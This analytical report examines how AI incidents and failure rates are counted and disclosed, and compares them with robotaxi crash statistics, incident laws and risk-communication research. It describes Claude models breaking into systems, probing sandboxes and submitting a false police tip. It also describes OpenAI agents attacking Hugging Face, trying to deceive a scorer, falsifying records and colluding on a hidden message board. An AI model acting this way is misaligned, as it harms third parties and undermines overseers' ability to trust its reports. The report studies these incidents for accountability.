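The numerators differ almost as much as the denominators. In the simulation, faking an identity was enough to count as severely harmful. The July search counted only successful break-ins, so even AISI's worst case, an attempt that the institute says caused no harm, might not have qualified.

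The July count shows that Anthropic's archive contained at least six such runs, which was the main thing the affected organisations and other developers needed to know. Of the three results, AISI's is the best measure of how often Mythos 5 oversteps its limits on the real internet, but only in that kind of test. The 82% is best used to compare models. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use.

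These figures don't estimate the risk to an ordinary customer. Customers rarely ask Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic says the classifiers on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it reported in July. But the problem isn't confined to cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic also tested models on simulated coding and data tasks that they couldn't complete without probing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment they are supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs.

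In describing that result, Anthropic also wrongly calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox. Its own chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The chart does support the broader claim that newer models did better, since Opus 5 tried in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### Whether a simulated attack counts

In every simulated run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning described the whole environment, or at least the people in it, as fake. That was correct, so the 82% is hard to interpret. A model that recognises a simulation might behave well outside it, just as people can shoot at each other in video games without being dangerous.

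In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed their own incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would state that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

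This seems right for Mythos 5, because the same excuse had appeared when it attacked real targets. It is less clear for newer models, which have no comparable record on the real internet.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Such awareness could raise the failure rate, because a model that thinks its targets are fake may attack them more readily, or lower it, because a model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may be more careful. If the second effect is strong, the fall from 82% to about a third overstates the improvement outside tests.

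### "Minimal real-world impact" and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins.

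Anthropic introduced these cases by category, without a rate or a total. It also withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders can't easily check whether the impact was minimal.

One case could be checked because the police talked about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

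"Minimal impact" is a fair description of what happened in Philadelphia, but only because a spam filter blocked the tip. If the tip had got through, investigators might have spent time on it or contacted the victim's family. Several of the year's other incidents also did less damage than they might have because somebody else's defences worked. For example, the public software registry removed Mythos 5's harmful package within about an hour. The small impact in Philadelphia therefore doesn't show that an agent submitting a form on another website would do as little harm.

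Anthropic's task setup made such a case likely. Very few web pages invite tips about murders, but an agent that visits enough random pages will eventually reach one. The most informative rate would be the number of sensitive forms Claude submitted divided by the number it came across.

The police objected to both the tip and the delay in notifying them. They said in a statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notification to 7 October, 81 days after the tip and two days before the report. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, also stresses that the police heard nothing for months. The Business Times (2026) reports that they called the delay "unacceptable".

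Anthropic had been much faster in July, when it took three days after identifying the incidents to notify the organisations whose systems Claude had entered. It may have been slower with the tip because it took longer to find it, not because it delayed reporting it. Its September search would not have drawn public attention to the tip in any case, since Anthropic reported only that it had found no other incidents as severe as the break-ins. That statement is consistent with the October report, but a reader who took it to mean that Claude had done nothing else wrong would have been mistaken.

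### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's first account of its own incident also changed, again mainly on motive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both independent research groups.

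Some of the test's tasks were, by mistake, impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours, agents given these tasks had found other ways to produce correct answers. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained illegitimately, including stolen solutions, so they looked for ways to deceive it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included that check.

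The two explanations call for different remedies. A company whose agents steal answers can store the answers more securely. If the agents are trying to defeat the scoring itself, the company also needs to remove impossible tasks and protect its records from tampering.

Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of what they had done. All the falsification they saw was on a small scale. Chatbot failures may already go uncounted because users forget to report a bad reply. Tampering adds a new difficulty because it alters the evidence that investigators would use to count failures.

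The investigation also found that roughly 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Anthropic's July report, summarising what OpenAI had disclosed, uses the phrase "several of their models". A company can run many copies of one model, so the phrase is compatible with 700 agents, but few readers would have guessed that so many were involved.

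How common this behaviour was depends on which agents one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If it launched 20,000, 3.5% of them took part in the attack. Among the 1,200 on the message board, the share was 58%. The first percentage is more useful for planning another large test, and the second for understanding what agents do once they can communicate. The agents recruited and instructed one another, so neither percentage measures independent failures. Comparisons between companies depend even more on whether one counts incidents or runs. OpenAI had one incident involving about 700 runs, while Anthropic had four incidents involving seven runs in total.

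Anthropic later tried a simplified simulation of the attack on its own models. None of its eight released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This supports Anthropic's suspicion that rewarding cheating in training makes such attacks more likely. The zeros are weaker evidence because the error bar on the 38% suggests about 50 runs, and if each released model was also run about 50 times, its true attack rate could still be up to about 6%.

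### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published reports on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91 (Fortune, 2026). The investigators' report is the better source on the agents' motives and cooperation, but OpenAI had decided which part of the story the investigators could cover.

OpenAI asked for answers to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July, from which almost all the transcripts came. The questions did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans for preventing a repeat. The figure of 700 therefore counts only the agents that attacked Hugging Face, not all those that misbehaved that summer.

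Wijk and colleagues say they analysed only agents that had used the message board at some point, so their findings don't show how agents that never found it behaved. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. They also warn that their data don't include every message related to the attack.

The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Unusually, they also say they were aware that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers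 should probably trust the report's account of the agents more than its tone about OpenAI, which it repeatedly thanks.

The report also does not verify OpenAI's own report. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

### Speed and accuracy

Anthropic published its first account a week after it began searching, and says that its preliminary analysis suffered because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It might have got the explanation right in July if it had waited until September, but waiting would have had a cost. Anthropic only started looking because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. It urged other developers to search their own records too, and every week of delay would have left them less likely to do so. (The affected organisations are a weaker argument for early publication,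 since a company can notify them privately.)

Anthropic could also have avoided the mistake without publishing later. In July it knew that Claude had called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and that statement would have needed no correction. Instead, it wrote that Claude believed this, which happened to make the incidents look less alarming. Anthropic said that the post reflected its current understanding and might change, but such a general warning doesn't tell readers which claims are uncertain. Here the counts were much more certain than the account of Claude's beliefs.

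In July, OpenAI correctly reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but a closer review did not support the reason it gave. An agent's motives take longer to establish than its actions because someone has to read long transcripts, test alternative explanations and consider that the model's account of itself may be wrong.

Outsiders helped in both cases. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while preparing material for METR, before METR had done any investigating. At OpenAI, the investigators had planned to spend two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data in their first two drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. AISI could test models from several companies, and it found that Mythos 5's problem was not unique to Anthropic.

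The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Like the public incident databases, a list of this kind can't give a failure rate on its own.

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four of its incidents for an initial eight weeks, compared with the six days METR had at OpenAI. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

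## Weighing severity: driverless-car crash data and AI incident laws

Readers would learn little from a log of AI incidents like the one METR wants if a false tip caught by a spam filter and a break-in at another company each counted as one entry. Road-safety researchers have long faced this problem, because a scraped bumper and a fatal collision both count as crashes. Driverless cars have some of the most detailed public failure rates of any AI system, and those rates separate crashes by severity.

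### Three ways to count harm

A developer can publish a separate rate for each class of severity, such as minor and serious injuries. It can also multiply each class's rate by a weight for its severity and publish the sum. Or it can describe every severe case individually, which gives no rate but tells readers what happened.

Take the invented chatbot whose developer cut its failures from 1,600 a week to 800. Suppose that 10 of the original failures were grave, meaning that the chatbot encouraged someone to kill themselves, and that the others were mild, such as leaving out a helpline number. The new model makes far fewer mild mistakes but 30 grave ones. The number of conversations hasn't changed, so counts can stand in for rates:

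| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Mild failures | 1,590 | 770 |
| Grave failures | 10 | 30 |
| All failures | 1,600 | 800 |
| Weighted harm, if a grave failure counts as 10 mild ones | 1,690 | 1,070 |
| Weighted harm, if a grave failure counts as 100 mild ones | 2,590 | 3,770 |

Total failures halve, but severity-weighted harm rises by 46% with a weight of 100 and falls by 37% with a weight of 10. Harm is unchanged at a weight of 41, so a developer that wanted to report an improvement could choose a weight of 20 and truthfully say that severity-weighted harm fell.

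Even official weights can hide an increase in severe harm. In its cost-benefit analyses, the US Department of Transportation values a minor injury at 0.3% of a death and a serious injury at 10.5%, which makes one serious injury worth 35 minor ones. With a weight of 35, the chatbot's weighted harm would fall by 6%, although three times as many people had been encouraged to kill themselves. A developer that publishes a weighted sum should therefore also publish the rate for each class, so that readers can apply their own weights. If every class has improved, the weighted sum will improve whichever weights they choose.

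Separate rates become unreliable when grave failures are very rare. If the old model had one such failure and the new model had three, the difference could easily be chance. Reading those four conversations would be more useful than comparing the rates.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes separate rates for several classes of crash. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026:

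| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The rate is lower in every class, so the choice of weights doesn't matter here. A raw count of crashes would be much less informative. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, each vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

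The human figures come from police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

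Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its crashed vehicles per mile with national crashes per mile would make human drivers look about 1.8 times as safe as they are.

Waymo gives 95% confidence intervals, which matter most for crashes that cause serious injury or death. Its percentages imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three events, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in both Atlanta and Los Angeles, where it had no such crashes. This is strong evidence in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, but weak evidence in Atlanta, where they would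 have had about two. By the rule of three, zero crashes in Atlanta's 8.6 million miles is compatible with a rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

Independent research broadly supports Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The researchers judged this case by case, and found that only 22% of 736 crashes across all driverless-car companies qualified. Smart Cities Dive gives Waymo's crash rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

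The size of the benefit depends on crash severity and the city. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes but 55% fewer police-reported ones. In San Francisco, the insurance institute found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both figures could be right, since they cover different crashes and periods and are adjusted differently, but quoting the 90% as a reduction in all crashes would be misleading. In Austin, the institute's figure was 4% higher than the human rate, based on a small sample.

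### Criticism of Waymo's figures

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from academics. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, points out that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures too, so this mainly limits where its results apply. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Waymo's cars drive about half their California miles without passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer because Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

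Koopman's objection about software is harder to answer. Waymo combines miles from many software versions, and a bad update could make the next version much more dangerous. He suggests that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that splitting the miles would leave too few for reliable comparisons. That is true for the most serious crashes but less so for minor ones.

Waymo also combines deaths with serious injuries. Zipper reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, neither of which was directly Waymo's fault. That is a higher rate than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, but the difference could be chance, because a driver with exactly the average rate would have about a 48% probability of at least two deaths over the same distance. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and Koopman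 thinks it will need about 2 billion miles to do so.

Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a crash. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The same month, many Waymo cars froze during a power cut in San Francisco and blocked major junctions.

Zipper's last objection is that cheap, pleasant robotaxis could increase driving enough to cancel the safety gain. If Waymo has 80% fewer crashes per mile, total crashes would rise only if it added more than four new miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. (Waymo writes that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80%, which appears to be an arithmetic mistake.)

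### Tesla's changing comparisons

Most of Tesla's figures concern a driver-assistance feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which drives the car while a human watches, ready to take over. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief said a car using FSD was ten times safer. By November Tesla was claiming seven times fewer major collisions, and *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) gives the latest claim as nine times fewer.

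A Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026) found that the tenfold claim was based on a comparison of different kinds of crash. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for other cars it counted crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of them too mild to trigger an airbag. A statistician who compared airbag crashes for both groups found that Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between crashes.

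Tesla changed its method in November 2025. It stopped counting miles driven with Autopilot, an older system intended for highways, and began to report highway and other driving separately. But it still compared crashes that deployed airbags with crashes that required a tow truck. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) gives the new figures as one major collision per 5.1 million miles with FSD, against one per 699,000 miles for the average American vehicle.

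Even without that mismatch, a difference in road type would distort the comparison. According to *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025), Tesla put the American average at one major collision per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles elsewhere. About 64% of FSD miles were on highways at the time. If average drivers had driven the same mix of roads, they would have had one major collision per 880,000 miles. That is about 20% fewer collisions per mile than Tesla's overall average for American drivers, with no improvement in their driving.

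That explains only a small part of a sevenfold gap, but dividing roads into two categories is very coarse. Koopman notes that death rates on different kinds of highway can differ by a factor of five or more. The highway baseline is also partly an assumption, because federal data had no matching breakdown and Tesla instead used the ratio of highway to other crashes from its own manually driven cars.

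The cars and drivers differ too. Carrier Management reports that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, which means many of the other cars lack automatic emergency braking. FSD's users may also be wealthier or more careful than average, and they can switch FSD off when driving gets difficult.

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of one major collision per 855,000 miles for manually driven Teslas without active safety features and one per 660,000 miles for all American drivers. Koopman says these Teslas date from before 2014, so they are about as old as the average car. They still had 23% fewer major collisions per mile, which suggests that Tesla's drivers, their routes or Tesla's counting method explain part of FSD's advantage.

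A fairer comparison is between Teslas with FSD on and newer Teslas that people drive themselves. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application for approval in Europe, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD (1.7 to 3.2 times fewer), depending on the type of road. Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that the result doesn't prove FSD was the cause. Presenting the result with these caveats is much better than a headline of "7x", though Stan (2026), in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, reports that Tesla also presented its self-published figures to Swedish and Dutch regulators.

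The dossier also reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of European testing. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a rate as high as one collision per 264,000 miles, which is well above the American average for major collisions.

Tesla's count omits some crashes. Tesla includes a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while federal reporting rules use a 30-second window. Two US senators also write in a letter that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla also redacts details from its federal crash reports. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three deadly crashes found in those redacted records.

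Tesla's critics have made unfair comparisons too. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, eight times the rate for human drivers. But robotaxi companies report many bumps that ordinary drivers don't. If only 22% of the 14 were serious enough to report to the police, as in the insurance institute's study, the robotaxis had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 1.6, and that difference could easily be chance. (The share may be higher now, because regulators raised the reporting threshold in 2025.)

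Motorhead's headline finding also needs careful reading. The newsletter reports that airbag crashes in Teslas using driver assistance rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere in the first nine months of 2026. FSD use also grew, though more slowly than crashes, according to the newsletter. The share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%, which alone would raise the crash rate by about 7% at Tesla's baseline rates.

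### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise told journalists that the human driver had caused the crash and that its own car had braked hard. Both statements were true, but Cruise left out the dragging and kept giving reporters this account after it knew what had happened. Its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, also omitted the dragging.

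Cruise's meetings with officials are more ambiguous. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to show regulators the full video without explaining it. Connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

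California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Zipper adds that the injured woman received a roughly $10 million settlement, and that General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

A crash rate would not have revealed the fact Cruise left out, which was that its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after first stopping. The pedestrian was already in a serious-injury crash by then, so the dragging did not change the crash count. But it was the most important fact about the robotaxi's behaviour, because a human driver would probably have remained stopped. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, who leads an association of state road-safety officials, as saying that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of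 miles and not by "a single viral video". That is right for estimating how often the cars crash, but regulators needed a full account of this one case to discover a dangerous fault.

### What carries over to chatbots

A mile is a rough measure of exposure to risk, but a mile on a San Francisco street is reasonably similar for Waymo and a human driver. Chatbot messages are less comparable, because one could be about a recipe and another about a suicide plan. The nearest equivalent to a mile on a comparable street is a conversation with a person at risk, and the developer must detect those conversations before it can count them.

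Harm is also easier to observe on the road. It is clear whether an airbag deployed, and American police grade injuries on a common scale. A chatbot's user may come to harm days after a conversation, where the developer can't see it, and people may disagree about whether the chatbot contributed. Chatbots also lack a benchmark like the human crash rate, since nobody knows how often friends or search engines respond badly to the same people.

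Even for cars, databases built on news reports are a poor substitute for mandatory reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incident count includes near misses and covers several places, while the mileage covers only California. The paper includes a caution about the comparison.

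Chatbot developers could still copy some of Waymo's practices. They could publish separate rates for mild and serious failures, along with the number of relevant conversations, and let outsiders download the underlying counts. They could also start a new count with each major model, as Koopman wants for cars. The case for this is even stronger for chatbots, because an update like OpenAI's in April 2025 can change a model's behaviour overnight.

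Agents are somewhat more like cars, because a deleted database or an unauthorised login usually leaves a record. The break-ins by Claude and OpenAI's agents were also so few and varied that individual reports are more useful than a rate.

### Who sees reports of serious AI incidents

The main laws on AI incidents require companies to report to governments, not to the public:

| | What counts as serious | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public receives |
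|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | Nothing guaranteed |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly catastrophic harm, injury from loss of control or stolen models, and some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals once a year |
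| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar to California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report |
| OECD framework | Categories close to the EU's | None, because it is voluntary | Whoever adopts it | Depends on who adopts it |

The EU's definition is the broadest of the three laws because it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. But Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, which do not normally include general chatbots. The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for most uses, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's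 AI Office.

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers would probably not have to report a chatbot that encouraged one person's suicide, Grok's sexualised images or the false police tip. They might have to report an agent that deceived them to escape monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

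California's law exempts the incident reports from public-records requests, so the public will learn little from the state about individual incidents. The state's first annual summary is due in 2027, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A summary that gave only the number of critical incidents would also lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

The OECD's framework, published in 2025, is a non-binding template. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, for recording details such as what happened, who was affected and how severe the harm was. Governments that adopted it could compare their records, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them.

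American road-safety law has nearly the opposite gap. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports, though Tesla redacts parts of its own, but doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage. The insurance institute could calculate a rate for Waymo only because Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily. In their letter, the senators ask NHTSA to require companies to disclose mileage, fleet size and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA has described its reports as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies.

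### When the law treats a true statement as misleading

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising even when every statement in it is true. Under its 1983 policy, advertising is deceptive if a representation or omission is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The FTC judges the overall impression, so an accurate footnote doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline.

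In the best-known example, Kraft advertised its Singles cheese as a source of calcium by saying that each slice was made from five ounces of milk. This was true, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertisements were deceptive. Tesla's comparison of airbag crashes with towed cars is open to a similar objection, because readers would assume that both figures cover the same kind of crash. However, Carrier Management reports that the FTC has brought no enforcement action against Tesla. A California judge found Tesla's marketing of Autopilot deceptive in December 2025, but that case concerned its product names and descriptions, not its crash statistics.

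It is less clear how the test applies to an incident statement. A blog post that reassures users may influence whether they keep paying for a chatbot, which would make the post more like advertising. The FTC would still have to show what impression reasonable readers took from it. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That prohibition doesn't cover statements about ordinary failures.

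A federal securities rule, 10b-5(b), protects investors by prohibiting companies from leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what they did say misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), shareholders complained that Macquarie had not told them how a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened its oil-storage business. The Supreme Court unanimously decided that silence alone does not violate the rule, even when another regulation requires disclosure, but a half-truth does. The court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake, which is silence, with one who tells them he had dessert, which is a half-truth.

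Under this rule, a company that publishes a 65% improvement but hides a very poor starting rate takes a legal risk that it could avoid by publishing nothing. Investors would still have to prove that the missing rate was material and that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, but the risk gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against publishing any figure. Mandatory reports reduce that incentive, because a company that must describe an incident can't protect itself by staying silent. Cruise paid its federal penalties for leaving information out of legally required reports.

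## What experiments show about failure statistics and trust

American law can treat a true statement as deceptive if it misleads reasonable people. Psychologists have tested how people react to risk figures, stories about single victims, admissions of uncertainty and algorithms that make mistakes. Most of their experiments measure how much people trust a number or its source. A good incident statement should help people trust a system as much as it deserves and no more, which is harder than getting them to trust it.

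### More trust and better-placed trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews decades of research on how people use automatic systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People can trust automation too much or too little. When an automated navigation system failed on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators trusted automation too little and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

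Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. Anna accepts all of them, including the 10 wrong ones. Ben accepts 85 of the right answers and only 2 of the wrong ones. Ben trusts the chatbot less than Anna does, but he is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. An experiment that measured only average trust would rank Anna above Ben.

Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two finer measures of trust. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the system's ability changes. Specificity is how closely trust matches differences in ability between the system's functions or over time. Someone who trusts Google's AI Overviews equally on film trivia and on diets for cancer patients has low specificity, and a single accuracy figure for the whole product does not improve it.

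Being suspicious in general doesn't necessarily make people better at judging what to trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This was a single unexpected result, but studies of trust between people also find that trusting people are no more gullible than others.

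The review also sorts the evidence behind trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A failure rate is evidence only about performance. When Claude's users suspected Anthropic of making the model worse to save computing power, their concern was about purpose, and even a failure rate of zero would not have addressed it.

### The same risk as a percentage and as a frequency

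Natural frequencies are generally easier to understand than percentages, but they can also be more frightening. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether a hospital patient was likely to become violent. In one experiment, 21% refused to discharge the patient after reading that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, while 41% refused after reading that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence.

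Neither group was clearly wrong, because there is no agreed level of risk at which a patient should stay in hospital. But both groups had the same information, so the wording alone roughly doubled the refusals. Slovic and colleagues think frequencies bring more frightening images to mind. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up paper, gives a similar explanation, that 20 violent patients are easier to picture than a 20% probability.

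Jurors face the same problem when an expert testifies about a defendant. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* tested several formats for presenting risk on 155 people who had served on criminal juries. Based on that research, Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* advises experts to present a risk in several formats together so that jurors don't overestimate it.

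OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It could also have written "15 in every 10,000 users" or "1.2 million people". If readers react as the clinicians did, they would find the percentage the least alarming of the three. They may not, because the clinicians were deciding about one patient, while OpenAI's readers were judging a product.

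The size of the denominator matters too. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes earlier research in which ten deaths caused much more concern in a community of 200 people than in a population of many millions. It suggests that people find a proportion easy to judge because it lies between 0% and 100%, whereas a number of lives has no obvious scale. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten studies with 9,187 participants and finds that the easiest feature of a project to evaluate is the proportion of people it would save. This may be why a rate like one in 7 million is so reassuring. It looks tiny without any comparison, while the number of people affected is hard to judge even for a reader who works it out.

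### One victim against many

Developers often worry that the public will give one shocking case more weight than millions of harmless conversations. The classic evidence for this comes from research on charitable giving. Small and colleagues paid people on a university campus $5 to complete an unrelated survey, then asked them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her picture, while others read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans.

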